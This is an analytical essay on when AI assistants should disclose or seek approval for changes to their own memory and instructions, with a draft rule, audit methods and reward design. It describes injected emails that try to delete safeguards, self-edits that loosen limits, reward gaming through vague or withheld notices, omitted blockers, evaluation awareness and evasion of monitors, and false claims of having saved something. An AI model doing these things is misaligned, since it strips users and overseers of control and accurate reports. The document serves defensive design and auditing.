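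Stored information can be dangerous even when its source is clear. A fraudulent email might give new bank details for a supplier, and the assistant could store them, correctly labelled as the email's claim, and later pay the wrong account. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues propose software that compares the risk of an action with the trust level of the memories it is based on. In their tests, the software blocked every unauthorised high-risk action as long as the source labels, confirmations and risk ratings were intact. The agent could still use untrusted memories for the low-risk purposes they tested. By the same rule, an assistant could use the hotel's email to answer a question about check-in, but would need the user to confirm the supplier's new account before paying.

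A user who says "remember this booking" about an email approves saving the dates and the address, but not an instruction elsewhere in that email. If outside content prompts the assistant to remove its rule about asking before it sends email, the product layer should reject the edit without asking the user to approve it. The user can always ask for that change directly, and few legitimate documents would include such a request.

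## Writing the rule

A builder who knows when an assistant should ask, tell or stay quiet still has to write a rule that a model can follow and a user can understand. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and Microsoft has published advice for designers of AI products. Each of these texts answers part of the question, though none is mainly about an assistant's changes to its own state.

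### Self-modification in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added two rules in September 2025 that require models that take actions to act within a scope agreed with the user, and to control and communicate side effects. In the version published that October (OpenAI, 2025), a scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. It also needs a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because this "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

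In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to arrange a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a scope with a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour time limit, and use of the user's saved travel account for all bookings. Suppose it also saves the note "use the saved travel account for bookings". The scope expires after a day, but the note remains and could lead the assistant to charge that account months later. So a time limit on actions needs a matching limit on any permission the assistant saves while acting. OpenAI suggests storing each scope as a structured record, with fields such as the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. A builder could add a field for allowed writes.

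The same version prohibits "self-modification" unless the assistant's instructions explicitly authorise it, and groups it with hacking and deception as a high-risk activity. The rule doesn't define the term. If any lasting change to the assistant's behaviour counts, saving a preference for short replies is self-modification. OpenAI can't have meant to forbid that, since it gave ChatGPT a tool for saving memories. If the tool itself counts as authorisation, the rule permits anything the tool can store. If only changes to weights or program code count as self-modification, the rule doesn't cover case (c), where the assistant edits a line of text and stops asking before it sends email.

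It makes more sense to define self-modification by its effect. A write would count if it loosened a limit on what the assistant may do, or on what it has to tell its principal. Deleting the email rule would be self-modification, but noting a preference for short replies wouldn't. The definition also covers a memory such as "the user is happy for routine emails to go out", which looks like an ordinary fact about the user but has much the same effect as deleting the rule.

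OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files on the user's computer and expanding permissions, but not changing the assistant's own memory. The list is only illustrative, and OpenAI's general aim of avoiding "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" applies well to a bad memory entry. But almost everything on the list happens outside the assistant, so a model trained on it could learn to treat its own notes as harmless. Adding "saving or changing text that will guide later sessions" to the list would fix this.

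After updates in December 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it broadly similar to the old one. The new version has a section on human oversight, which requires the model to support correction and make its actions legible, and a note that the model shouldn't get around restrictions by indirect means. Rewriting the text of a restriction is arguably one such means.

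The new version also has a section on memory and context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't claim to have saved or deleted something without knowing that it did. It also shouldn't store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. That casts some doubt on case (a), because a user who complains twice in one afternoon about long answers may be in a hurry, and hasn't said that the preference should last. The assistant can settle this by adding "I'll keep answers short in later chats too, unless you only meant today."

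Most of the other principles KIberblick describes concern how the model uses stored information, not when it should announce a save. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, while features such as memory belong to the wider product. The team that builds a nightly memory process therefore needs its own written rule.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's guidelines

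Anthropic calls Claude's constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude. Askell and colleagues wrote it mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Under the constitution, Claude should be "broadly safe", which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude should be proactively transparent with its principals about its reasoning and about anything relevant to safety. It also shouldn't influence the training, values or instructions of AI models, including itself, in ways its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

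That test suits self-edits better than a simple ban on self-modification, because it explicitly mentions instructions and depends on what the principal would think. Few users would forbid a note about short replies, but many would object if the assistant dropped its email rule. However, the model has to predict the principal's view, and it could wrongly assume agreement, as Claude Code's classifier has done. If the model expects the principal to object, it should stop, but expecting no objection isn't enough reason to make a serious change.

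The constitution also says that when Claude writes instructions or memories for itself or other agents, it should make them clear and make any approval behind them easy to verify. Instead of "No need to ask before emailing the user's sister", Claude should write "On 3 December the user said not to ask before replying to their sister" and link to the message. Neither passage requires Claude to announce each memory it saves.

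Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction, written well before assistants could edit their own instructions, advise designers to personalise a product by learning from what users do, and to "inform the user when the AI system adds or updates its capabilities". The advice to inform users applies to new capabilities, not to each thing the assistant learns or does. For example, telling a user that the assistant can now schedule tasks doesn't tell them that it has scheduled one. Read literally, the guideline does cover skills, since an assistant that builds its own tool for transcribing voice messages has added a capability.

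Another guideline, which comes closer to disclosing what the system has learned, advises designers to show immediately how a user's action will affect the system's later behaviour. That works for a change the user has just caused, such as a switch to shorter answers, but not for a guess that a background process makes overnight, because the user hasn't just done anything.

### Changes approved in advance

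Medical software companies also need to change their products after approval. A firm that sells software for reading scans may want to retrain it every few months, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The firm can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

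Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- **A description of the changes.** The firm lists specific changes, such as retraining the software to read images from another make of scanner.
- **A protocol.** The firm explains what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
- **An impact assessment.** The firm weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

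If the firm wants to make a change outside the plan, or can't follow the protocol, it generally has to go back to the FDA. It can't use the plan to give the device a different purpose.

A builder could treat classes of writes in the same way. For example, a user might agree once to let the assistant save preferences about the length, layout and language of replies. The software would check that each entry belonged to that class, that the user had asked for the change in conversation, and that the entry contained no other personal details. If so, it would save the entry without notifying the user. An entry that failed a check would go through the normal process, and the assistant couldn't widen the class on its own.

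The comparison is limited because FDA experts examine evidence, while a user may only tick a box. A device maker can also test each new version before patients use it, but nobody tests each memory. Advance approval therefore suits changes that do little harm when they go wrong and are easy to undo, and the builder should test each class of changes before offering it to anyone. In a business, an administrator could properly review a broader plan, as long as it covered only matters the business has the authority to decide.

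### A draft rule

The following rule is short enough to fit in a model's instructions or on a help page.

- **Record everything.** The product layer logs every change to persistent state, with the old text, the new text, the time and the source. The principal can read the log, and the assistant answers questions about it truthfully.
- **Ask before a change that would:**
  - loosen a limit on what the assistant may do or must disclose;
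  - store sensitive information about a person that the user hasn't asked it to keep;
  - turn outside material into a claim about the user or an instruction to the assistant; or
  - allow serious harm before the principal could undo it, for example by spending money, contacting other people or opening private records for a new purpose.
- **Don't make a change that needs approval but isn't worth a question.**
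- **Give notice** of any other change that would probably surprise the principal, or whose effects they would be unlikely to see.
- **Only record the rest.** If unsure whether to ask, ask. If unsure whether to give notice, put the change in the next digest.
- **Overrides.** A user's request approves what they asked for and nothing more. Users can choose more or fewer notices, and can approve a specific class of harmless changes in advance. Operators can forbid kinds of change, require more approvals, and choose how many notices users get at first.
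- **Floor.** Nobody can turn off the log or permit false answers about it. A general permission never covers loosening a limit, and outside material never counts as approval. An operator can't consent on a user's behalf to storing sensitive information about that user.

The four conditions for asking the principal cover how the change affects behaviour, how sensitive it is, where it came from and how easily the principal can reverse it. A change that meets none of these but is likely to surprise the principal leads only to a notice, because a surprising change can be harmless.

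The floor limits users as well as operators. A user who says "stop bothering me, change whatever you like" will get fewer notices, but that remark doesn't allow the assistant to delete its email rule. A user who fairly objects that the assistant and the email are theirs can grant that freedom at any time just by saying "send email without asking". The floor also applies only to products whose maker controls the software, since someone who runs OpenClaw on their own machine can rewrite any part of it.

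A log that nobody can turn off creates a privacy problem. If a user deletes a memory about their health, the log still contains the old text. The user should be able to erase that text too, leaving only a line that records when the assistant saved an entry and when the user removed it.

### The four example changes

The table applies the rule to the four cases. The hiking question has two rows because the assistant could save either the guess or the request.

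| Change | What decides it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Short replies | The user may not see what a short answer leaves out | Notice, as a line in the reply |
| (b) A possible heart condition | A sensitive guess that isn't worth a question | Don't save |
| (b) A request for flat trails with seating | The user said it and would expect it | Record |
| (c) Email without asking | Loosens a limit | Approval from whoever set the limit |
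| (d) Monthly bank review | Opens private records for a new purpose | Approval |

An assistant that saves an entry telling itself to keep replies short has less reason to notify the user if the entry also says to keep warnings and important trade-offs. If the user has approved formatting preferences in advance, a record of the change is enough.

The rule has a gap in case (b). An assistant that stores only the request for flat trails can still guess at a heart condition whenever it reads that entry, and let the guess affect its advice. The guess changes no stored text, so a rule about writes doesn't apply. The builder also needs a rule about use, such as the new Model Spec's instruction that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available".

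Only the condition about serious harm applies to the bank review, because the task loosens no existing limit and the idea didn't come from outside material. If the builder removed that condition to shorten the rule, the assistant could create the review and merely mention it.

### A shared family assistant

Suppose two parents, a fifteen-year-old and a grandmother share an assistant that they talk to through a kitchen speaker and their own phones. The draft rule refers to "the principal", but the assistant here has four principals.

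The teenager asks the speaker about the side effects of antidepressants. The rule requires the assistant to ask before saving anything about this, but if it asks aloud, anyone in the kitchen will hear. KIberblick describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Notices and approval requests need the same care. The assistant should send this request to the teenager's phone, and if it can't tell who is speaking, it shouldn't save sensitive information.

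Each person therefore needs a private memory, where the assistant should save what they say by default. This also protects the mother's plans for a surprise party, which the father would otherwise find in the family log. Before the assistant moves an entry into shared memory, it should ask the person who supplied it. If the entry is sensitive and describes another family member, the assistant should ask that family member too.

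Changes to shared rules need approval from whoever has authority over the matter. If the grandmother tells the assistant it needn't check before ordering groceries, but the orders go on the mother's card, the mother has to agree. The assistant can report a harmless change to shared memory, such as a new default supermarket, in a digest that everyone receives.

The rule doesn't settle whether parents may read a teenager's private log. Parents have a strong claim to see a six-year-old's log, but a fifteen-year-old has a reasonable claim to some privacy, and the law differs between countries. Whatever the builder decides, the assistant should not save anything to the log until it has told the teenager which people can read it.

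### An operator who wants no notices

A company that runs a language-learning app might tell its assistant never to mention memory, because notices interrupt lessons. That reason is sensible, and learners would expect a tutor to remember the kind of thing the assistant stores, such as "confuses the two past tenses". Under the rule, the company can set notices to the lowest level by default, but learners can still read the log and turn notices on.

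An online shop might give its assistant the same instruction. The assistant stores "will pay more for fast delivery" and then lists the expensive options first. The customer is unlikely to work out why, and the shop profits from not telling them. The draft rule requires a notice here but also lets the operator reduce notices, so the floor must also bar operators from turning off notice of a change that affects what the user pays. If the shop doesn't want to announce such entries, it can stop the assistant from saving them.

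One objection is that model developers shouldn't micromanage the businesses that use their models. OpenAI gives these businesses broad latitude because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. But competition only discourages restrictions that users can see, and a customer who never learns about the stored entry can't leave the shop because of it.

It is harder to say who would enforce the floor. Mowshowitz reports that the side-effects rule moved from the root level to the user level. No instruction can override a root-level rule, but in the 2025 version both developers and users could explicitly override user-level rules. If that is still so, a developer could tell the model not to report side effects, and the model would comply. Anthropic's constitution sets a firmer limit, since it lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn Claude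 against them.

Even if the model has a firm rule, the shop still controls its own software, including the memory storage. The model's developer can require a readable log in its contract with the shop, but can't add one to the shop's website itself. The model can refuse to deny that it has stored information about the customer, and it can decline to save an entry that the shop has told it to hide.

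### Fixed rules and judgment

The draft rule specifies when the assistant must ask, but the assistant still has to judge what would surprise a particular user. OpenAI gives several reasons for writing rules down even for very capable models. A model has little information beyond the current conversation and may lack information about other safeguards. Intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. And if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing definite to debate or revise. The point about values applies strongly to memory, since two equally capable models could reason well and still reach different conclusions about whether a user wants to hear about a saved guess.

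Rules also go out of date. The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, which newer models learn to do anyway. The draft rule's condition about health information could become outdated too. If a user says "I'm allergic to nuts, find me another recipe", the assistant has to ask whether to remember the allergy, which a good human assistant wouldn't ask. The question takes a second to answer, so the rule is tolerable for now, but a builder should stop requiring the question for allergies if nearly everyone says yes.

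OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec puts more weight on judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic also generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but its constitution accepts firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

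An edit that loosens a limit meets all of those conditions. It can affect every later session, the model would be judging how much authority it has, and anyone who can put text in front of the assistant would have a reason to argue for the edit. The assistant shouldn't weigh such arguments case by case, however good they sound. A missed notice is less serious because the log still contains the change, so the builder can let the model decide when to give notice and improve its decisions with examples.

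The examples need to be difficult. Mowshowitz criticises many of those in the new Spec because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about hard cases. An example in which the assistant asks before emptying a bank account would have the same fault. A more useful example would show the language tutor deciding whether "gets discouraged by corrections" is an ordinary note about learning or a sensitive one about the learner's mental health.

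OpenAI's standard for a good rule is that one reader can use it to answer a realistic prompt and another can clearly tell whether the answer follows the rule. A builder can test this before training by giving two people the draft rule and the same fifty changes from real use. If they disagree about which changes need approval, the builder should rewrite the conditions for asking. They will probably disagree more often about which changes would surprise a user, and no wording will remove all of that disagreement, because users differ too.

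## Training the behaviour and checking it

A builder can check whether an assistant follows the rule by comparing the assistant's stored state before and after a session. The comparison shows what changed regardless of what the assistant said, so it can also provide a training signal.

When a session starts, the product layer copies the assistant's persistent state (memories, standing instructions, skills and scheduled tasks). It makes another copy when the session ends and lists the differences. A person or a second model applies the disclosure rule to decide which differences needed a notice, then searches the conversation for every statement the assistant made about its state. Matching the differences to the statements shows which changes the assistant reported, which it left out, and which reports match no change.

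Comparing two copies of the assistant's persistent state, taken at different times, can't reveal a change that it made and reversed in between. For example, the assistant could delete its rule about asking before it sends email, send a message, and restore the rule, and the copies would be identical. A log of write operations can show both the deletion and the restoration.

Disclosure recall is the share of changes needing a notice that the assistant reported. Disclosure precision is the share of reported changes that happened as described. Suppose an assistant makes 40 changes in a month, ten of which need a notice. It accurately reports eight of those ten, but also reports two saves that never happened. Its recall is 8/10, or 0.8. Eight of its ten reports were true, so its precision is also 0.8.

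A report has to match the content of the change. If the assistant tells the user "I've saved that you like flat trails" when the entry reads "may have a heart condition", the report is false and the real change is still unreported.

The assistant's stated reason for a change is harder to check. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that the sources a system cites for a memory may be only part of the history that supports it. The paper's auditing method therefore also judges each memory against up to 12 more passages retrieved from earlier conversations. If a memory looks unfounded on its cited sources but sound with the extra passages, the problem is a poor citation, not a false memory. A memory that fails both checks may still be sound, because the search can miss the relevant passage.

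*MemoSync* (2026), a tool for programmers who work with coding agents, runs a similar check on how an agent uses its memories. A separate branch of the conversation reviews what the agent did and labels each finding "self-reported" or "audit-found". In one example, the agent recorded a payment as 12.5 although a stored rule required whole cents, and the audit caught it. A log of writes could carry the same labels, so users could see how often the software reported a change that the assistant hadn't.

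### What a single accuracy figure hides

In the example, the assistant was right in 38 of 42 cases, which comprised the 40 changes and the two invented saves. It reported eight changes that needed a notice and correctly left 30 minor ones to the log. Its 90% accuracy is misleading, because it failed to tell the user about two of the ten changes that needed a notice.

An assistant that never reported anything would score 75%, since it would be right about the 30 minor changes. If only ten of 1,000 changes needed a notice, it would score 99%.

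Assistants with opposite faults can also get almost the same accuracy. One that reports six of the ten changes and invents nothing scores 90%. One that reports all ten but also reports four saves that never happened scores 91%. A builder would need to make the first report more of its changes and stop the second from inventing saves.

The builder should track how many notices each user gets as well as recall and precision, because an assistant that truthfully announced all 40 changes would score perfectly on both while tiring its user. The builder should also break recall down by kind of change, because failing to report a deleted safeguard is much worse than failing to report a saved favourite seller. Changes that needed approval should be counted separately, since a report afterwards can't replace approval.

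Small samples also make recall hard to estimate. If an assistant reports eight of the ten changes it should have reported, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 0.5 to 0.94. With 800 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 0.77 and 0.82. Serious changes are rare, so a builder has to combine results from many sessions or set up sessions likely to produce them.

### A reward and the ways to game it

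In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simple score for disclosure would subtract a penalty:

penalty = *m* + 2*f* + 0.1*k*

Here *m* is the number of changes that needed a notice and didn't get one, *f* is the number of false reports, and *k* is the number of notices of any kind. The weights are invented. The table applies them to the month with 40 changes.

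| What the assistant does | *m* | *f* | *k* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports eight of the ten and invents two | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Reports nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reports all 40 changes | 0 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| Reports exactly the ten | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Saves nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty for each notice, an assistant that reported everything would score as well as one that reported only the right ten. The penalty rewards selective reporting, but it also gives the highest score to an assistant that never saves anything. Training could produce an assistant that is told a user is vegetarian and deliberately doesn't save it.

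Rewarding the model for each change it reports, instead of penalising it for each one it fails to report, would give it an incentive to make surprising changes so that it could report them.

So the builder needs a separate score for whether the memory is useful. *MemAudit* (2026) offers one way to calculate it, using simulated users with hidden characteristics that the agent never sees directly but can infer over a series of tasks. Afterwards, a model tries to infer those characteristics from what remains in memory, and a judge compares its answers with the truth. An assistant that saved nothing would score badly. But the builder must choose the characteristics carefully, because rewarding an assistant for storing evidence of a user's health would teach it to save the guess about a heart condition.

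A model could also score well with vague notices. "I've updated my memory so that I can help you better" fits almost any change. The builder can catch this by giving a second model the old state and the notice, and asking it to describe the new state. If it can't, the notice counts as a miss. The same test catches a notice that mentions a preference for short replies but leaves out an inference about the user's health saved in the same turn. Penalising long notices would discourage the model from pasting in whole files to pass the test.

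Other tricks involve where and how the model stores things. If the software counts changed entries, the model can pack ten claims into one entry, so the software should count claims. If the software checks only the memory folder, the model can keep notes in a draft email or a calendar event. The builder can't list every trick in advance, so someone should read the highest-scoring sessions to see how the model got its scores.

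### Training models to admit what they did

Some researchers have trained models to report on their own conduct in other settings. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes self-report fine-tuning. In the training examples, a user asks a factual question, such as the term for cell death due to injury or disease. The model answers correctly in some examples (necrosis) and falsely in others (apoptosis). The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly in both cases. The researchers used questions the model could answer, so it could recognise a false answer, and they varied the wording of the follow-up question.

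*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models trained this way also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests very different from the training questions. This is encouraging for memory, because no builder can include every kind of write in the training data.

A builder could create similar examples by asking an assistant at the end of a session whether it had changed anything that would affect later ones. The before-and-after comparison would supply the right answer. About half of the sessions should contain no change, or the model may learn to always say yes. Some of the rest should include a change made by a background process, where the right answer is that the assistant needs to check the log. Many users will never ask this question, so the builder also has to train the assistant to give notices unprompted.

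In December 2025, OpenAI published work on training models to confess their failures. *Split Personality Training* points out that both this method and self-report fine-tuning change the weights the model uses for its normal work, so training for honesty could in theory make the model worse at other tasks. The paper's own method trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can switch on and off, and keeps it off while the main model works.

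That separation would also help with memory, because a reward for good reports would change only the adapter and so couldn't train the main model to save less. The adapter could still learn to report everything or to write vaguely, so the penalties for both would still be necessary. Its only evidence would be the conversation, unless the software also gave it the log.

Training a model to report writes to its persistent state should be easier than training it to confess its motives, because the product layer stores what was written and the report can be checked against that record. A developer who wants to reward a model for admitting a hidden objective first has to find out what the objective is.

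Honest reporting can get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

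Failing to mention a missing file differs from failing to mention a memory change, but both leave something important out of the model's account of what happened. Disclosure recall could likewise fall from one model to the next while broader test scores stay level, so a builder should measure it again whenever the model changes.

The Codex result also suggests trying a clear instruction before any training, since a builder can write and test one in an afternoon.

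### Stored details that users couldn't see

Outside auditors usually can't copy a company's memory stores, so they have to work from what the product displays and how it answers questions. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) did this with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, collecting about 3,800 conversations in June and July 2026.

The researchers invented two people and specified 83 attributes for each, including age, diet, income, medical conditions and criminal record. They chose unusual values so that an assistant was unlikely to get one right from general knowledge. They then held ordinary conversations in which these attributes came up, without asking the assistant to remember anything.

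Next they deleted the chats but kept the saved memories, and looked for the details by reading the memory page, asking general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up in any of these checks. GPT-4.1 judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500. The table gives percentages of the 83 attributes.

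| Assistant | Found by any method | On the memory page | Given in answer to general questions | Given when asked by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemini | 33.7 | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Replika | 59.0 | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 |

Jarin and colleagues summarise the gap as about 20%, meaning that questions about named attributes revealed about 20 percentage points more than the memory page did. On average, they found 49% of the attributes by some method and 21% on the memory page, so a user reading the page would have seen less than half of what the assistants had stored. Asking the assistant what it remembers wasn't a good substitute, as Claude gave five attributes in answer to general questions, though its memory page listed 21.

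Claude's results also show how totals can mislead. Its page displayed 21 attributes, and it gave 21 when asked by name, so the paper lists the gap as zero. But the researchers found 26 attributes in all, five of which weren't on the page.

A correct answer proves that the product kept a detail somewhere, but not that it kept a hidden memory entry. With saved memories in place, ChatGPT gave the right detail in 35.0% of its answers about named attributes. The researchers then also deleted the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again, and 26.7% of the answers were still right. Much of what ChatGPT recalled therefore didn't depend on anything they could delete. It may have come from a profile built in the background or from copies of chats that OpenAI's systems hadn't yet removed. Either way, ChatGPT could still use information that the user thought was gone.

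After the same deletion, Copilot gave the right detail in 23.8% of answers, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. Anyone repeating the audit should also put the questions to a new account to see how often an assistant guesses correctly, since some attributes, such as gender, have few likely values.

An assistant's answer can also depend on how an auditor phrases the question. Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when the researchers asked for it directly, then revealed it in response to an adversarial prompt. The researchers' adversarial prompts included tasks that required the detail, unfinished sentences and invented emergencies. An auditor who asks only once could mistake a denial for proof that the assistant hasn't stored the information.

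Outgoing messages can also reveal what an assistant has stored. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails, 59 of the 83 attributes appeared in at least one message, though the user hadn't mentioned them in that conversation. The researchers used adversarial prompts, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use.

In another part of the study, the simulated user pasted in a document containing words such as "remember", then asked for help with the text. The share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%. Copilot's memory page, which had shown nothing after ordinary conversations, now showed 39.8% of the attributes. The page may have listed what Copilot took to be explicit requests and left out what it had picked up on its own. If so, it omitted the memories that users were least likely to expect.

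The audit covered only two invented people. OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's memory system in June, while the study was under way, and Anthropic announced a new one for Claude in August. The figures are therefore better evidence that a memory page can be badly incomplete than of which assistant is best today.

### Claims of saving

When the simulated user pasted in those documents, the researchers also recorded whether each assistant acknowledged saving the details. Gemini acknowledged 82.3% of the attempts, but the researchers later found only 44.6% of the attributes. Claude acknowledged 21.2% of the attempts, and they found 47.0% of the attributes. If these figures are taken at face value, Gemini often claimed to have saved things it hadn't (low disclosure precision), and Claude often saved things without saying so (low recall).

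Both could have innocent explanations. The researchers deleted the chats before looking for the attributes, which may have removed details that Gemini had kept. At the time, a background process summarised Claude's chats into memory every 24 hours, so Claude could have declined to save something in conversation that the process stored later. The percentages also count different things, since one covers attempts to save and the other covers attributes found at least once.

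A builder with access to the product layer can check directly whether the assistant made the change it claims. For each claim such as "I've added that to my memory", the software looks for a successful write in the same turn with matching content. If it finds none, it can make the assistant correct the reply before the user sees it. This check requires no judgement about what would surprise the user, so builders have little reason to leave it out.

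Claims about background work need a similar check. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, looks at whether the process meant to consolidate a companion's memories ran at all. If an assistant's instructions describe a nightly review of its notes, it might tell its user that it did the review even if the job failed. The assistant should make that claim only if the log shows the job finished.

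### What research on memory neglects

Most research on assistants' memory isn't designed to catch these problems. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that researchers concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, recovering from errors or giving it up. They call validation, the check on a write before the system relies on it, "the missing gate". They also found that researchers study how to revise an entry but not how to update everything derived from it. For example, if a user corrects their address in a note, a skill that orders groceries may keep using the old address.

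Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a scoped map of the field, not a full census, so it shows the direction of the imbalance better than its size. But the imbalance helps explain why an assistant can do well on a memory test without telling its user what it has stored. A typical test checks whether the assistant gives the right answer later, so an assistant that secretly stored the right fact would pass.

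The survey proposes a different kind of test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. It feeds a system a series of events, takes snapshots of its state, and scores how the state changed and whether the system can recover from errors. The protocol is meant to ensure, among other things, that a record's scope doesn't widen over time, that deletions carry through, and that provenance is preserved. For example, if a user deletes a note about a heart condition, the next snapshot shouldn't contain a summary that still mentions it.

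A builder could add the assistant's messages to each snapshot and calculate disclosure recall and precision from the same run. In a pilot, however, Ding and colleagues found that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information their protocol needs. If the software never stored an entry's source, an auditor can't check it.

### Version histories, logs and access requests

Users have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Where the Evidence Lives* observes that those who can see an assistant's memory see only its contents at one moment. A version history can prove what was in an instruction file on 3 December and a day later, and it lets the user restore the old version.

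A version history is weaker evidence of who made a change. If the assistant works under the user's account, the history may credit its edits to the user, so the software should give the assistant its own identity. Someone with enough access can also rewrite the history. For example, a programming assistant with permission to force-push could remove the record of its edit from a shared repository.

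A tamper-evident log makes such rewriting detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one letter of the text changes. The software calculates the fingerprint of each new entry *e* together with the previous fingerprint:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*)

If somebody later alters entry 12, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. This helps only if someone has kept a fingerprint from before the alteration, because otherwise whoever controls the log could recalculate the whole chain. The software could send the latest fingerprint to the user's phone once a day.

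With that copy, the user can prove that nobody has changed the entries up to that day, but not that the entries were true when the software wrote them or that it logged every change. If the assistant edits a file through a terminal command that the logger doesn't cover, the chain remains valid, and only comparing the file before and after would show the edit.

Removing an entry from a log like this would break the chain. To respect the user's right to erase sensitive text, the software can keep the text outside the chain and log only a fingerprint of the text combined with a long random number. When the user erases the text, the software deletes the number too. If the fingerprint were made from the text alone, someone could guess that the deleted text read "User has a heart condition", calculate the fingerprint and see whether it matched.

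People who use a company's product usually can't inspect its logs, but those protected by the GDPR can request a copy of their data, as the ChatGPT users in Dash and colleagues' study did. The reply shows only what the company says it holds at that time, so a user who makes two requests six months apart will miss anything the assistant stored and deleted in between.

A user or regulator can test whether the company's reply to a data request is complete by borrowing the method of Jarin and colleagues. The tester would mention an unusual invented detail to the assistant, request the data, and then ask about the detail in a new conversation. If the assistant recalls the detail but the data provided doesn't contain it, the company has left something out.

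Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose all information associated with a user that can influence an agent's later behaviour. This is better than requiring disclosure only of "saved memories", because a company can't avoid it by moving information from the memory page to a background profile. They also recommend testing deletion by checking that a deleted detail no longer appears in answers or affects the assistant's use of tools.

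### What an audit can miss

A before-and-after comparison covers only the places the auditor thought to copy. To look for others, the auditor can give the assistant an unusual detail, clear every known store, and ask about it. If the assistant recalls the detail, there is another store. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence, because the assistant may have kept the detail but failed to retrieve it for that question.

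A model's score can overstate how many changes the user hears about, because background processes make changes too. Suppose ten changes in a week need a notice. The model makes four of them in conversation and reports all four, while a nightly process makes the other six and nobody reports those. The model's recall is 1.0, but the user hears about only 40% of the changes. The builder should calculate both figures, because the first shows whether the model needs more training and the second shows whether the product needs better notices.

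Comparing a model's weights before and after training produces billions of small numerical differences, and an auditor can't tell from them that the assistant now asks fewer questions. The auditor can only give both versions the same prompts and compare how they behave, which will miss any difference that the prompts don't bring out. At present this is mostly a question for the developer's own testing, but some researchers are building systems that store memories in part of the network as they run. Listing what had changed in such a memory would be as hard as deleting information from it, which Jarin and colleagues note could be difficult.

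Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An assistant that recognises a test could report every write during it but leave some out when working for real users.

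The before-and-after comparison holds up better than most tests against this, because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning and works on ordinary sessions. Even if a model disguises why it edited a file, the comparison still shows that the text changed. Real sessions contain private conversations, so the software should do the matching on the user's own device where it can, and send the builder only the counts. The builder can then compare these with the results from staged sessions. If recall is 0.95 in staged sessions and 0.7 in real ones for the same kinds of change, the lower figure describes the behaviour users get.
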